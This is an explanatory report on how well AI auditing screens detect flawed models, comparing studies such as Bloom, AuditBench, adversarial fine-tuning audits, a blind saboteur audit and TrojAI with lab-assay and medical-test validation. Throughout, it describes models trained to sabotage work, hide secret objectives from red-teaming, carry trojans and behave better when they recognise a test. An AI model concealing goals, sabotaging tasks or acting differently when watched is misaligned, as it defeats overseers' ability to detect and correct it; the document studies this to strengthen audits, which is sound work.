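The rates near zero probably inflate the top two scores a little. If the ordinary model's true rate were 2%, those scores would be 0.63 and 0.36. Hard-coding means writing a program that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. The instructed model did this more than twice as often as the ordinary one, but Z' is only 0.27 because the ordinary model also did it often. The weakest of the organisms that Bloom separated showed its quirk in about 12% of rollouts. Z' would be −0.15 even if the ordinary model never showed that quirk.

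Each score is for a single pair of models, so it doesn't show whether Bloom would separate other flatterers from other honest models.

For self-promotion, the instructed model scored lower than the ordinary one. Z' doesn't show this, because its formula uses only the size of the difference. The ordinary model did promote itself as often as its score indicated, so the screen had probably worked and the negative control had failed, but a developer who looked only at Z' would have blamed the screen.

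To try to prevent this, Gupta and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 3.7 as the ordinary model for any quirk that Sonnet 4 was known to have. Several of the ordinary models still had some of the trait under test. Bloom's summary of one ordinary model reported a concerning level of emotional engagement in 40% of its conversations, and another summary reported deliberately poor safety research in 14% of scenarios.

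The separation also depended on which model played the user. With the same controls and judge, replacing Claude Opus 4.1 with GPT-5 cut the gap for the increasing-pep quirk from about 6 points to about 1. If individual rollouts had a standard deviation of 2 points and each model's score were the mean of 50 rollouts, Z' would be 0.72 for the 6-point gap and −0.70 for the 1-point gap.

Gupta and colleagues also tried 11 judge models on their 40 hand-scored transcripts. They used the Spearman correlation to measure how well each model's scores agreed with the hand scores. It is 1 when both sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-5 scored 0.47. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest, at 0.23. The Claude models had an advantage, because Gupta and colleagues had refined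 the judging prompts by correcting those models' mistakes. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be from about 0.74 to 0.93.

A screen that separates controls well can still rank ordinary models inconsistently. In a further test, Bloom ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work when judging it. The order matched Anthropic's earlier evaluation of this bias, but it changed with the settings. Gupta and colleagues measured how consistent the rankings were with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the testing model did. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under nearly every setting, while the other three models changed places.

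*BLOOM-WILT* extends Bloom to bring out the target behaviour more often. The auditor revises its approach after each round, and the sampling favours responses that show the behaviour over others the model was equally likely to give. Across four models and eight behaviours, the method beat the baseline auditor in 30 of 32 combinations and overturned the earlier safety rankings. For one small model, the average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 100%. The original screen had therefore missed about half of what a stronger screen could bring out in that model, and a Z' calculated from obvious quirks would not have revealed this.

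### Finding a flaw that nobody has named

Bloom starts from a description of the behaviour to look for, which a developer auditing a new model may not have. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents both with and without such a description. Gupta and colleagues took their ten quirks from this paper.

One agent built tests for behaviours from descriptions of them. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with a model without knowing what was wrong with it. It brought out seven of ten implanted behaviours, but it also produced many other suspicious transcripts, and a person had to review them all.

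The hardest task was an auditing game, in which the auditor must work out the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. Three of four human teams had succeeded. A single investigator agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Bricken and colleagues had used this game to develop the agent, so 42% may be optimistic for an unfamiliar model. Anthropic later rebuilt the game's model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and it too hid its goal from automated red-teaming.

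*AuditBench* shows more clearly how much harder it is to find an unnamed flaw, because it tested the same models with the flaw named and unnamed. It trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. For each behaviour, it generated 50 scenarios designed to elicit that behaviour and counted how often each model showed it. All 56 models showed the behaviour they were trained to have more often than the original Llama did.

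The researchers then gave each model to an investigator agent that did not know which behaviour to look for. The agent could talk to the model before making ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Over 16 runs on each model, the success rate was 35.5%. It was 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

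The agent missed the flaws in most runs, even though a test aimed at them could detect them. Sometimes this was because it never saw the behaviour. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so the agent rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation. When the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, some models invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

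In other cases the agent saw the behaviour but misinterpreted it. Summaries of conversations with the peppy models described their growing enthusiasm, which agents mistook for sycophancy. The peppiness quirk was one of the easiest for Bloom to detect. Bloom was looking for it specifically and found it in nearly every rollout of the instructed model.

The agent's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, when it could read summaries from Petri, Anthropic's general auditing tool. It found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Agents with the summaries did about a third as much testing of their own, and half of them spent that testing on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so they were a poor match for these quirks.

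Success also varied with how the researchers trained the models. They taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They then trained all of them not to confess, using either corrected answers alone or a method that also penalised confessions. Every combination covered the same 14 behaviours, but averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination (documents and corrected answers alone) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and penalties). A developer who validated a screen only on the easiest models would overestimate its sensitivity to the hardest more than twofold.

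*AuditBench* has no equivalent of a solvent well for its agent. The researchers used untrained Llama to check the strength of the behaviours, but they measured the agent's 35.5% success rate only on models trained to have one of those behaviours. The false positive rate is therefore unknown, and part of the success could be guesswork. An agent that always included flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion among its ten guesses would be right about 12 of the 56 models, or 21%, without testing any of them. The researchers acknowledge that untrained Llama may have quirks of its own, which makes it harder to say what counts as a correct answer. Running the agent on untrained Llama and counting how often it names each of the 14 behaviours would show how much of the 35.5% is real detection.

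### Same AUROC, different detection rates

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) did include benign models and report a false positive rate. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and an attacker can use this to remove a model's safeguards. The training data may look harmless, for example because the harmful part is encoded or makes up only 1% of the examples. The resulting model may also pass ordinary safety tests and misbehave only when the attacker prompts it in a particular way.

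The researchers made eight such adversarial models and five benign ones, and had an AI agent audit each model 20 times with each of nine sets of tools. The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10, so each set of tools has scores from 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 audits of benign ones. The table shows the share of the 160 adversarial audits in which the agent caught the model, at three false positive rates. In a tailored benchmark, the agent can adapt standard harmful requests to the suspected attack.

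| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, model queries, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Training data, model queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| As above, plus summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| As above, plus summaries and a Python tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

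The last two settings have the same AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate, one caught 4.2% of adversarial audits and the other caught 56.2%.

A few benign audits with very high scores account for the difference between the detection rates of 56.2% with the Python tool and 4.2% without it. With the tool, a threshold of 9 flagged 90 of the 160 adversarial audits and one of the 100 benign ones. Without it, no adversarial audit scored higher than the highest benign audit, so every threshold that caught an attack also raised a false alarm. Allowing five false alarms instead of one raised the detection rate without the tool to 59.5%, almost the same as with it. The 4.2% is probably an interpolation between two thresholds, since it isn't a whole number of audits out of 160.

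AUROC barely reflects this difference because it averages the detection rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. If we join the reported points with straight lines, the Python setting's advantage between 0% and 5% adds about 0.013 to its AUROC. The other setting can offset this if its detection rate is an average of 1.4 percentage points higher from 5% to 100%. A company that reviews every flagged customer by hand would never use most of those false positive rates.

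Formulas that assume bell curves would not have predicted either result. If both groups are equally noisy, an AUROC of 0.811 corresponds to an SSMD of 0.88, a Z' of about −3.8 and a detection rate of 14% at a false positive rate of 1%. A developer who needs the detection rate at a strict threshold has to measure it at that threshold.

The 56.2% is also the best of nine results at that false positive rate, and Egler and colleagues chose the threshold using the same audits. Which setting looked best depended on a single benign audit. If they had allowed no false positives, the best setting would have been the tailored benchmark without the summaries, at 45.3%, and the full set of tools would have caught only 6.2%.

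### Why five benign models cannot establish a 1% rate

One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. These audits were not independent, because they covered only five benign models, 20 times each. The agent tended to give high scores to one benign model, trained on data about proteins and disease, because it classified the data as containing false medical information. A company would see more false alarms if more of its customers submitted models like that one. Auditing the same five models another 20 times each would not show how common such models are.

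The study had only five benign models from which to estimate how often the agent would flag a new one. Even if the agent had never flagged any of the five, the exact binomial interval for that rate would extend up to 52%. Egler and colleagues would have needed about 370 benign models, with no false alarms, to bring that limit below 1%. Each audit with the simpler tools would cost roughly a dollar, but the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120.

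Some of the alarms counted as false may also have been correct. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally complied with harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Another benign model had learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes, which an attacker might exploit. As with Bloom's self-promoting control, it is unclear whether the screen or the label was wrong. Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to misbehave, so a better screen could have a higher measured false positive rate.

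The 56.2% detection rate has a similar limitation, since it is a share of audits and the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. The agent was least successful with a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. That training data contained no visible hint of the attack.

Combining audits helped a great deal. In one version, an agent read the reports of ten earlier audits, investigated further and gave its own score. Using only the training data and model queries, it caught 49.4% of adversarial audits with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Averaging several wells improves an assay in a similar way. However, repeating audits would not help with an attack that every audit misses.

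### Testing the judge before the experiment

Some researchers run a positive control before collecting their main results. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a model on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. A judge model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. Nadaf planned to stop if a model already known to be misaligned scored below 15% on this test, because the judge could not then detect the effect. The known misaligned model scored 24%, and the original model gave no misaligned answers in 400.

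This resembles a laboratory's rule for rejecting a plate, except that it sets a minimum for the positive control alone. With 400 answers from each model, Z' is about 0.73 if binomial noise is the only source of variation. It would probably be lower on new questions, because the 400 answers came from only eight questions and the rate of misaligned answers can differ greatly between questions.

The same kind of test failed to separate less misaligned models. Nadaf trained some models on insecure code and others on the same code presented as teaching material. Earlier research had found that the teaching version causes much less misalignment, so those models should have been close to a negative control. Instead, they gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the models trained on insecure code alone. All these rates are far below the known bad model's 24%,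 so passing the check was weak evidence that the judge could tell such models apart.

The judge also gave only about ten different alignment scores, so a rate based on a single cutoff mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a finer measure, the change in the probability that the model assigns to prepared misaligned answers. This measure did detect a small difference between the two kinds of training data, starting at the first training step.

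### An audit of deliberate saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested the full audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. The two benign models were the starting version and a copy trained on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow.

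Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then studied the results for two hours and classified all five models correctly. He gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being a saboteur, and each of the two benign models less than 50%. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 tries. With only three saboteurs, though, the exact interval for the audit's sensitivity extends down to 29%.

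Without the researcher, the automated agent identified only one of the three. The other two had average scores no worse than the benign models', and the agent did not flag them in its overall reports. Yet the individual transcripts contained clear sabotage, and some of the models had written down their intention to commit it. The summaries of those transcripts nearly always included this evidence, but it was lost when the agent combined thousands of results.

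Averaging can hide rare sabotage. Suppose 20 of a model's 2,000 transcripts show blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2. The sabotage raises the mean by only 0.08, which small differences in ordinary misbehaviour could easily mask. A Z' calculated from mean scores would suggest that the screen could not detect such a saboteur. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so a measure based on those might have separated the groups.

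The choice of negative control mattered here too. Both benign models misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5, so they would have stood out against it, as would all three saboteurs. A developer who used the released version as the only negative control would have calculated a high Z' for a screen that mostly detected the side effects of extra training. Treutlein and colleagues avoided this by including benign models whose training was similar to the saboteurs'.

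An audit that catches overt saboteurs can still miss milder problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

### Trojans

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, took the most systematic approach with its TrojAI programme, announced in 2019. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers built large sets of clean and trojaned models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Resilience Media, 2026). After each round, evaluators analysed the submissions to work out when each detector succeeded (IARPA, 2024). A Z' for kinds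 of model requires this design, with many different models in each group.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan became too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the trojan. It needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

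Success with one set of controls often did not carry over to another. A detector that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which hosted the public leaderboard, warns that a detector's score applies only to the set of models used in that test and does not indicate its general quality.

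The models labelled clean were not always free of trojans either. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", for example when a model learns to associate cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. Flagging such a model counts as a false positive, even though the detector has found a real weakness.

Reese and colleagues consider the detection problem unsolved for today's large language models. A trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a whole conversation, so there are far too many possible triggers for the older methods to search.

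### The results side by side

| Test | Known bad models | Known good models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (Gupta and colleagues) | 10 instructed models | The same models without the instructions | Separated 9 of 10 pairs |
| Test-building agent (Bricken and colleagues) | Models with a named behaviour | Models without it | Separated them in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent (Bricken and colleagues) | 10 implanted behaviours | Not part of the result | Found 7 of 10, with human review |
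| *AuditBench* | 56 models | None audited | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool |
| Fine-tuning audit (Egler and colleagues) | 8 models | 5 models | Caught 56.2% of adversarial audits at 1% false positives |
| Judge check (Nadaf) | 1 misaligned model | The original model | 24% misaligned answers, against 0 in 400 |
| Saboteur audit (Treutlein and colleagues) | 3 models | 2 models | All 5 correct with a researcher; the agent alone found 1 of 3 saboteurs |
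| TrojAI (Reese and colleagues) | Large sets of trojaned models | Large sets of clean models | Varied with the type of model |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. Bloom's 9 out of 10 refers to pairs of models that differed on a behaviour it was testing for, while the 35.5% in *AuditBench* is the rate of correct guesses about an unknown behaviour. A screen could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

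The results are also less independent than the number of rows suggests. Anthropic or its fellowship programme was involved in all of them except Nadaf's study and TrojAI. Bloom used the same ten quirks as Bricken and colleagues, and nine of those ten are among the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*. Most of the repetition was within studies, such as Bloom's three suites and the 16 runs per model in *AuditBench*. It shows how stable the results are for those models and behaviours. Treutlein and colleagues report a single round of their blind game, with one researcher as the auditor.

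## Do deliberately built failing models resemble the failures a screen must catch?

Researchers deliberately built nearly all the unsafe models in these tests and knew which flaw they were adding. A Z'-factor calculated from such models applies to other models like them. A model that goes wrong by accident may misbehave less often than the controls, fail in a way nobody has thought of, or behave well only during testing. Drug laboratories and doctors faced versions of this problem long before AI developers did, and medical researchers have measured how large its effect can be.

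### When a better score finds fewer compounds

Laboratories can raise Z' by using a stronger positive control, which Bray and Carpenter warn against, or by making the assay conditions more extreme. Extreme conditions can do more harm than a strong control because they can make the compounds harder to detect.

Bar and Zweifach searched for compounds that compete with phorbol dibutyrate. They used phorbol dibutyrate at 100 nanomoles per litre, which raised Z' above 0.5 but may have hidden the compounds they wanted. A rough calculation assumes that phorbol dibutyrate occupies half its targets at 5 nanomoles per litre, that the signal is proportional to the share occupied, that the noise is constant, and that Z' is exactly 0.5 at 100 nanomoles per litre. At 5 nanomoles per litre, the signal would be about half as large and Z' would drop to 0.05. The table compares the two versions of the assay,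 with a threshold three standard deviations from the uninhibited wells. A competitor's half-occupancy concentration is the one at which it would fill half the targets on its own.

| | 100 nanomoles | 5 nanomoles |
|---|---|---|
| Z' | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Competitor at its half-occupancy concentration: inhibition | 5% | 33% |
| Chance of detection | 0.7% | 18% |
| Competitor at ten times that concentration: inhibition | 32% | 83% |
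| Chance of detection | 81% | 99% |

The version with the much lower Z' is better at finding both. Z' is misleading here because a strong enough positive control blocks all the binding in either version, so the control doesn't show how easily a weaker competitor can block binding.

A strict cutoff can also make laboratories reject useful assays. Singh et al. (2014) suggest that laboratories doing image-based screening adopted quality statistics from simpler screens and, as a result, may have discarded assays that carried complex and valuable information. Bray and Carpenter report several successful screens that had a poor Z' or no positive control.

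### Severe cases and healthy volunteers

Doctors once hoped to diagnose bowel cancer by measuring carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein in the blood. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe an early study in which CEA was high in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and much lower in healthy people. When later studies included patients with earlier-stage cancers and people with other gut diseases, the test's accuracy "plummeted", and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening.

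The main problem with the early study was that its patients had advanced cancer, while doctors most wanted to find people with earlier disease. Jaeschke and colleagues wrote that "Almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected". The study's small size mattered less, because the exact binomial interval for 35 out of 36 extends down only to 85%, though that interval applies only to other people with advanced cancer.

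In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued, with CEA as one of two examples, that a test will look falsely accurate unless the study includes a broad enough range of people both with and without the disease. This became known as spectrum bias, although they did not use that term, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Testing severe cases raises the measured sensitivity because they are easier to detect, and testing healthy volunteers raises the measured specificity because they rarely have conditions that resemble the disease.

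Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect in 218 evaluations of medical tests. They summarised each test's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9, or 81. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies comparing diseased people with a separate control group gave ratios 3.0 times as high, on average, as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the 81 came from a study with separate controls, the ratio in ordinary patients might be about 27. If specificity stayed at 90%, sensitivity would then be 75%, and the test would miss 25% of cases instead of 10%.

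A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 studies, but only five of them compared severe cases with healthy controls. It estimated the inflation from this design at 4.9 times, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37. Inflation of 4.9 times would lower the sensitivity in the example to 65%.

Some tests show no such inflation. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* combined studies of AI systems that detect dying bone in hip scans. Sensitivity was 89% in eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in four studies whose controls had other diseases, the reverse of what spectrum bias would produce. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that leaving out four studies with separate control groups made little difference to overall accuracy. This is plausible for a test that detects the bacterium's DNA, since neither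 healthy people nor patients with other back problems should have any. The size of the bias depends on what the test detects and on how the controls differ from the real cases, so a developer can't use the 3.0 from medicine to correct the results of an AI screen.

### Strength

A model organism that misbehaves in most rollouts is like a patient with advanced cancer. Model organisms tend to show their flaws strongly because researchers train them on data focused on the flaw and often discard those that don't show it clearly.

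In the earlier example screen, the unsafe control misbehaves in 60% of rollouts and the safe control in 4%. The Z' for this pair is 0.48 with 50 rollouts and 0.74 with 200. The table gives the chance of flagging models with other failure rates, using thresholds that flag the safe control less than once in 250 screens.

| True failure rate | 50 rollouts, flagged at 7 failures | 200 rollouts, flagged at 17 failures |
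|---|---|---|
| 60% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 20% | 90% | practically 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 79% |
| 5% | 1% | 2% |

Both versions of the screen catch the unsafe control almost every time. The 50-rollout version misses about three-quarters of models that misbehave in 10% of rollouts. Those models may be the more dangerous ones, because a model that sabotages one task in ten could do more damage than one that flatters six users in ten.

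Accidental flaws are sometimes strong too. The ordinary model in the Bloom experiment promoted itself in about 65% of rollouts, although nobody had told it to. But a developer is likely to notice a flaw that common without a special screen, so the failures left for the screen will probably be weaker than those of the average deliberately built model.

### Kind

A developer can build a control only for a flaw that someone has thought of, and a screen that catches it may overlook a different one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, where they trained small models to have harmless quirks tied to a particular context, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. On unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average. At that rate, 50 rollouts without military scenarios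 would have about a 7% chance of including any mention of submarines. An investigator model that read answers to unrelated prompts could hardly ever work out what the quirk was.

Even when two models have the same flaw to the same degree, it can also be easier to find in one than in the other. Szablewski and colleagues used up to seven training methods to give models each of three quirks, and adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often on relevant prompts. They then tried to identify the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

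The oracle's answers led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% for models whose makers had worked the quirk into the normal training data. The last method is the most like the way a flaw might arise by accident. Repeating the training with the data in a different order barely changed the results, so the differences between methods were probably not due to chance.

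A screen that measured how often each model showed its quirk on relevant prompts would give nearly the same Z' for all these methods, because the rates were matched. The score would therefore not show that some of the flaws were much harder to detect by other means. This evidence is limited to models with about a billion parameters, harmless quirks and tools that read internal activity. Screens that look only at behaviour may depend less on how a flaw was introduced. But in *AuditBench*, where agents mostly talked to the models, the training method also changed the success rate more than twofold.

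Building a flaw into a model can also cause side effects that an accidental flaw would not. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published organisms that followed a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms scored 85.7% as well as the original model on a test of ordinary conversation, but 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. A different training method repaired much of the damage. Wang and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier projects. All had measured how often the organisms showed the intended behaviour, but none had fully measured their general conversational ability. *AuditBench* did check whether its models had become worse at following instructions.

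Side effects can bias a screen in either direction. A judge model may give an organism unusual scores because the organism's writing is broken, and the screen will then separate the controls without detecting the flaw. Damage can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues studied 19 of Szablewski's organisms with the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, and tended to find more traces of the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A developer could check for both problems by including benign models with the same amount of extra training.

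Neither team tested a flaw that had arisen by accident. Their results show that detection depends on how researchers build an organism, so any single set of organisms is a doubtful guide to natural failures. The results don't show how much detection differs between built and natural failures, or whether natural failures are always harder to find.

### Concealment

Unlike a chemical in an assay, a model can learn to hide what a screen is meant to detect. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which had a hidden objective of exploiting faults in a reward model, an AI system that scores another model's answers during training. The faults were fictional and included giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places, so the rebuilt model added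 both to its answers.

At each stage of training, the researchers gave the model 100 prompts for each of ten faults and counted how often it exploited them. The final version still did, even for five faults that the researchers had kept out of the later training. They also counted how often automated red-teaming made the model reveal what it was doing. Earlier versions often revealed it, but the final version almost never did, even when the red-teaming model already knew the secret. Two other questioning techniques, which had revealed something about the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, also failed.

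If a developer had used one of the earlier versions as the positive control and measured how often it revealed its objective, the screen would have separated it from an ordinary model. The final version had the same objective but would have scored like the ordinary model. A screen that counted film recommendations would have caught the final version easily, if the developer had known to look for them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the faults, though they were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

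A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially in unusual scenarios. Anthropic said that this did not undermine its assessment, but that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. It later reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Models don't always say when they suspect a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

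How much a screen weakens depends on how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour then changes. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If such a model recognised 43% of tests, the figure from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a failure rate of 60% would appear as 34%, and the 50-rollout screen would still flag the model nearly every time. A failure rate of 20% would appear as 11%, and the chance of flagging the model would fall from 90% to 34%. A model with the 60% failure rate would have to recognise about 90% of tests for its chance of being flagged to fall to 3%.

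This assumes that models are equally likely to recognise every scenario. If they mainly recognise the most extreme ones, which developers design to provoke the worst behaviour, the loss could be much greater for those behaviours.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. It-acted deceptively less often in the environments where it mentioned such tests more. Within single environments, however, there was no consistent link, so Apollo stopped treating the overall pattern as clear evidence that awareness had prevented deception. An obviously artificial environment might be easy to recognise as a test and also offer little reason to deceive, which would produce the overall pattern even if awareness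 had no effect on behaviour. The comparison within environments isn't conclusive either, because a model that recognises a test without saying so would count as unaware.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguish internally between tests and real use, but this need not affect what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, also treats detection and its effect on safety behaviour as separate questions.

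A single figure for awareness can therefore be misleading. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that think someone is testing their abilities from models that think someone is testing their safety. The overall rate can change while awareness of safety tests stays the same, so lowering the overall rate may not make the screen more reliable.

Some evaluators have decided that they cannot draw conclusions from clean results. One declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Transformer, an online publication about AI, quotes Apollo as saying of GPT-6 Astra that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. Misbehaviour in a test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves while it suspects someone is watching has a flaw. But a Z'-factor cannot remove the doubt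 about clean results if the organisms behave the same way whether or not they recognise the test.

### Better controls

Controls of graded strength would show how weak a flaw the screen can detect. ICCB-Longwood tells laboratories to test several dilutions of their positive control. A developer could make something similar by blending an organism with the model it came from:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

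Wang and colleagues use such blends to make organisms more natural. The blends range from the original model at q = 0 to the full organism at q = 1. The failure rate may not rise in proportion to q, so the developer would have to measure it for each blend.

The most useful result would be a detection limit, the lowest failure rate at which the screen flags, say, 95% of models. In the example with 50 rollouts, it is about 22%. Bray and Carpenter describe the V-factor, a version of Z' that averages the noise over a series of doses, but this average would hide the limit. With a safe control and organisms that fail at rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the V-factor would be about 0.4, close to the ordinary Z' of 0.48, although the screen misses most models that fail at 10%. Graded controls can show how strong the flaws they represent must be for the screen to catch them, but the developer can't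 learn from them how strong a real failure will be.

Controls should also be blind, because people who design a screen and know the planted flaws may unintentionally fit its scenarios to those flaws or let that knowledge affect how they read ambiguous transcripts. Lijmer and colleagues found a similar effect in medicine, where diagnostic odds ratios were 1.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9) in studies in which the person interpreting the reference test knew the result of the test under study. A separate team can plant the flaws and keep them secret until the auditors have answered, as in Anthropic's auditing game. That team should also include some unaltered models, so that "no flaw" is sometimes the right answer. Blinding makes the test fairer, but the test still covers only flaws that somebody imagined and knew how to build.

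Past failures avoid this limitation because nobody designed them. Bray and Carpenter note that laboratories with long-running assays accumulate positive controls, which can change the perceived limits of the assay. A developer could likewise keep a frozen copy of every model variant found to have a serious flaw and run each new screen on those copies. New failures do come to light. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

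The collection would still be biased, because it would leave out flaws that escaped every test and caused no visible incident. Old models may also be less capable than new ones, and so worse at recognising tests. Reusing the scenario from an incident is less informative than keeping the model, since a new model may have learned from similar scenarios in training. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify how one of the tests related both to the model's training and to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also identified which tests it had created after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

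Holding out whole kinds of flaw would show how well a screen detects flaws its designers did not use. *AuditBench* developed its tools on 12 models with six of the 14 behaviours, leaving eight that were not used for tuning. A developer could go further by choosing the scenarios and threshold with 13 behaviours, testing the screen on the fourteenth, and repeating this until each behaviour had been left out once. A large drop in detection on the left-out behaviours would show that the screen depended on knowing the flaws in advance.

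Even if the screen caught all 14 behaviours when they were left out, the exact binomial interval for the share of behaviours it can catch would extend down to 77%. The interval is valid only if future flaws resemble a random draw from the same pool as the 14. There is no reason to expect that, because people chose the 14 and accidents will produce the future ones.

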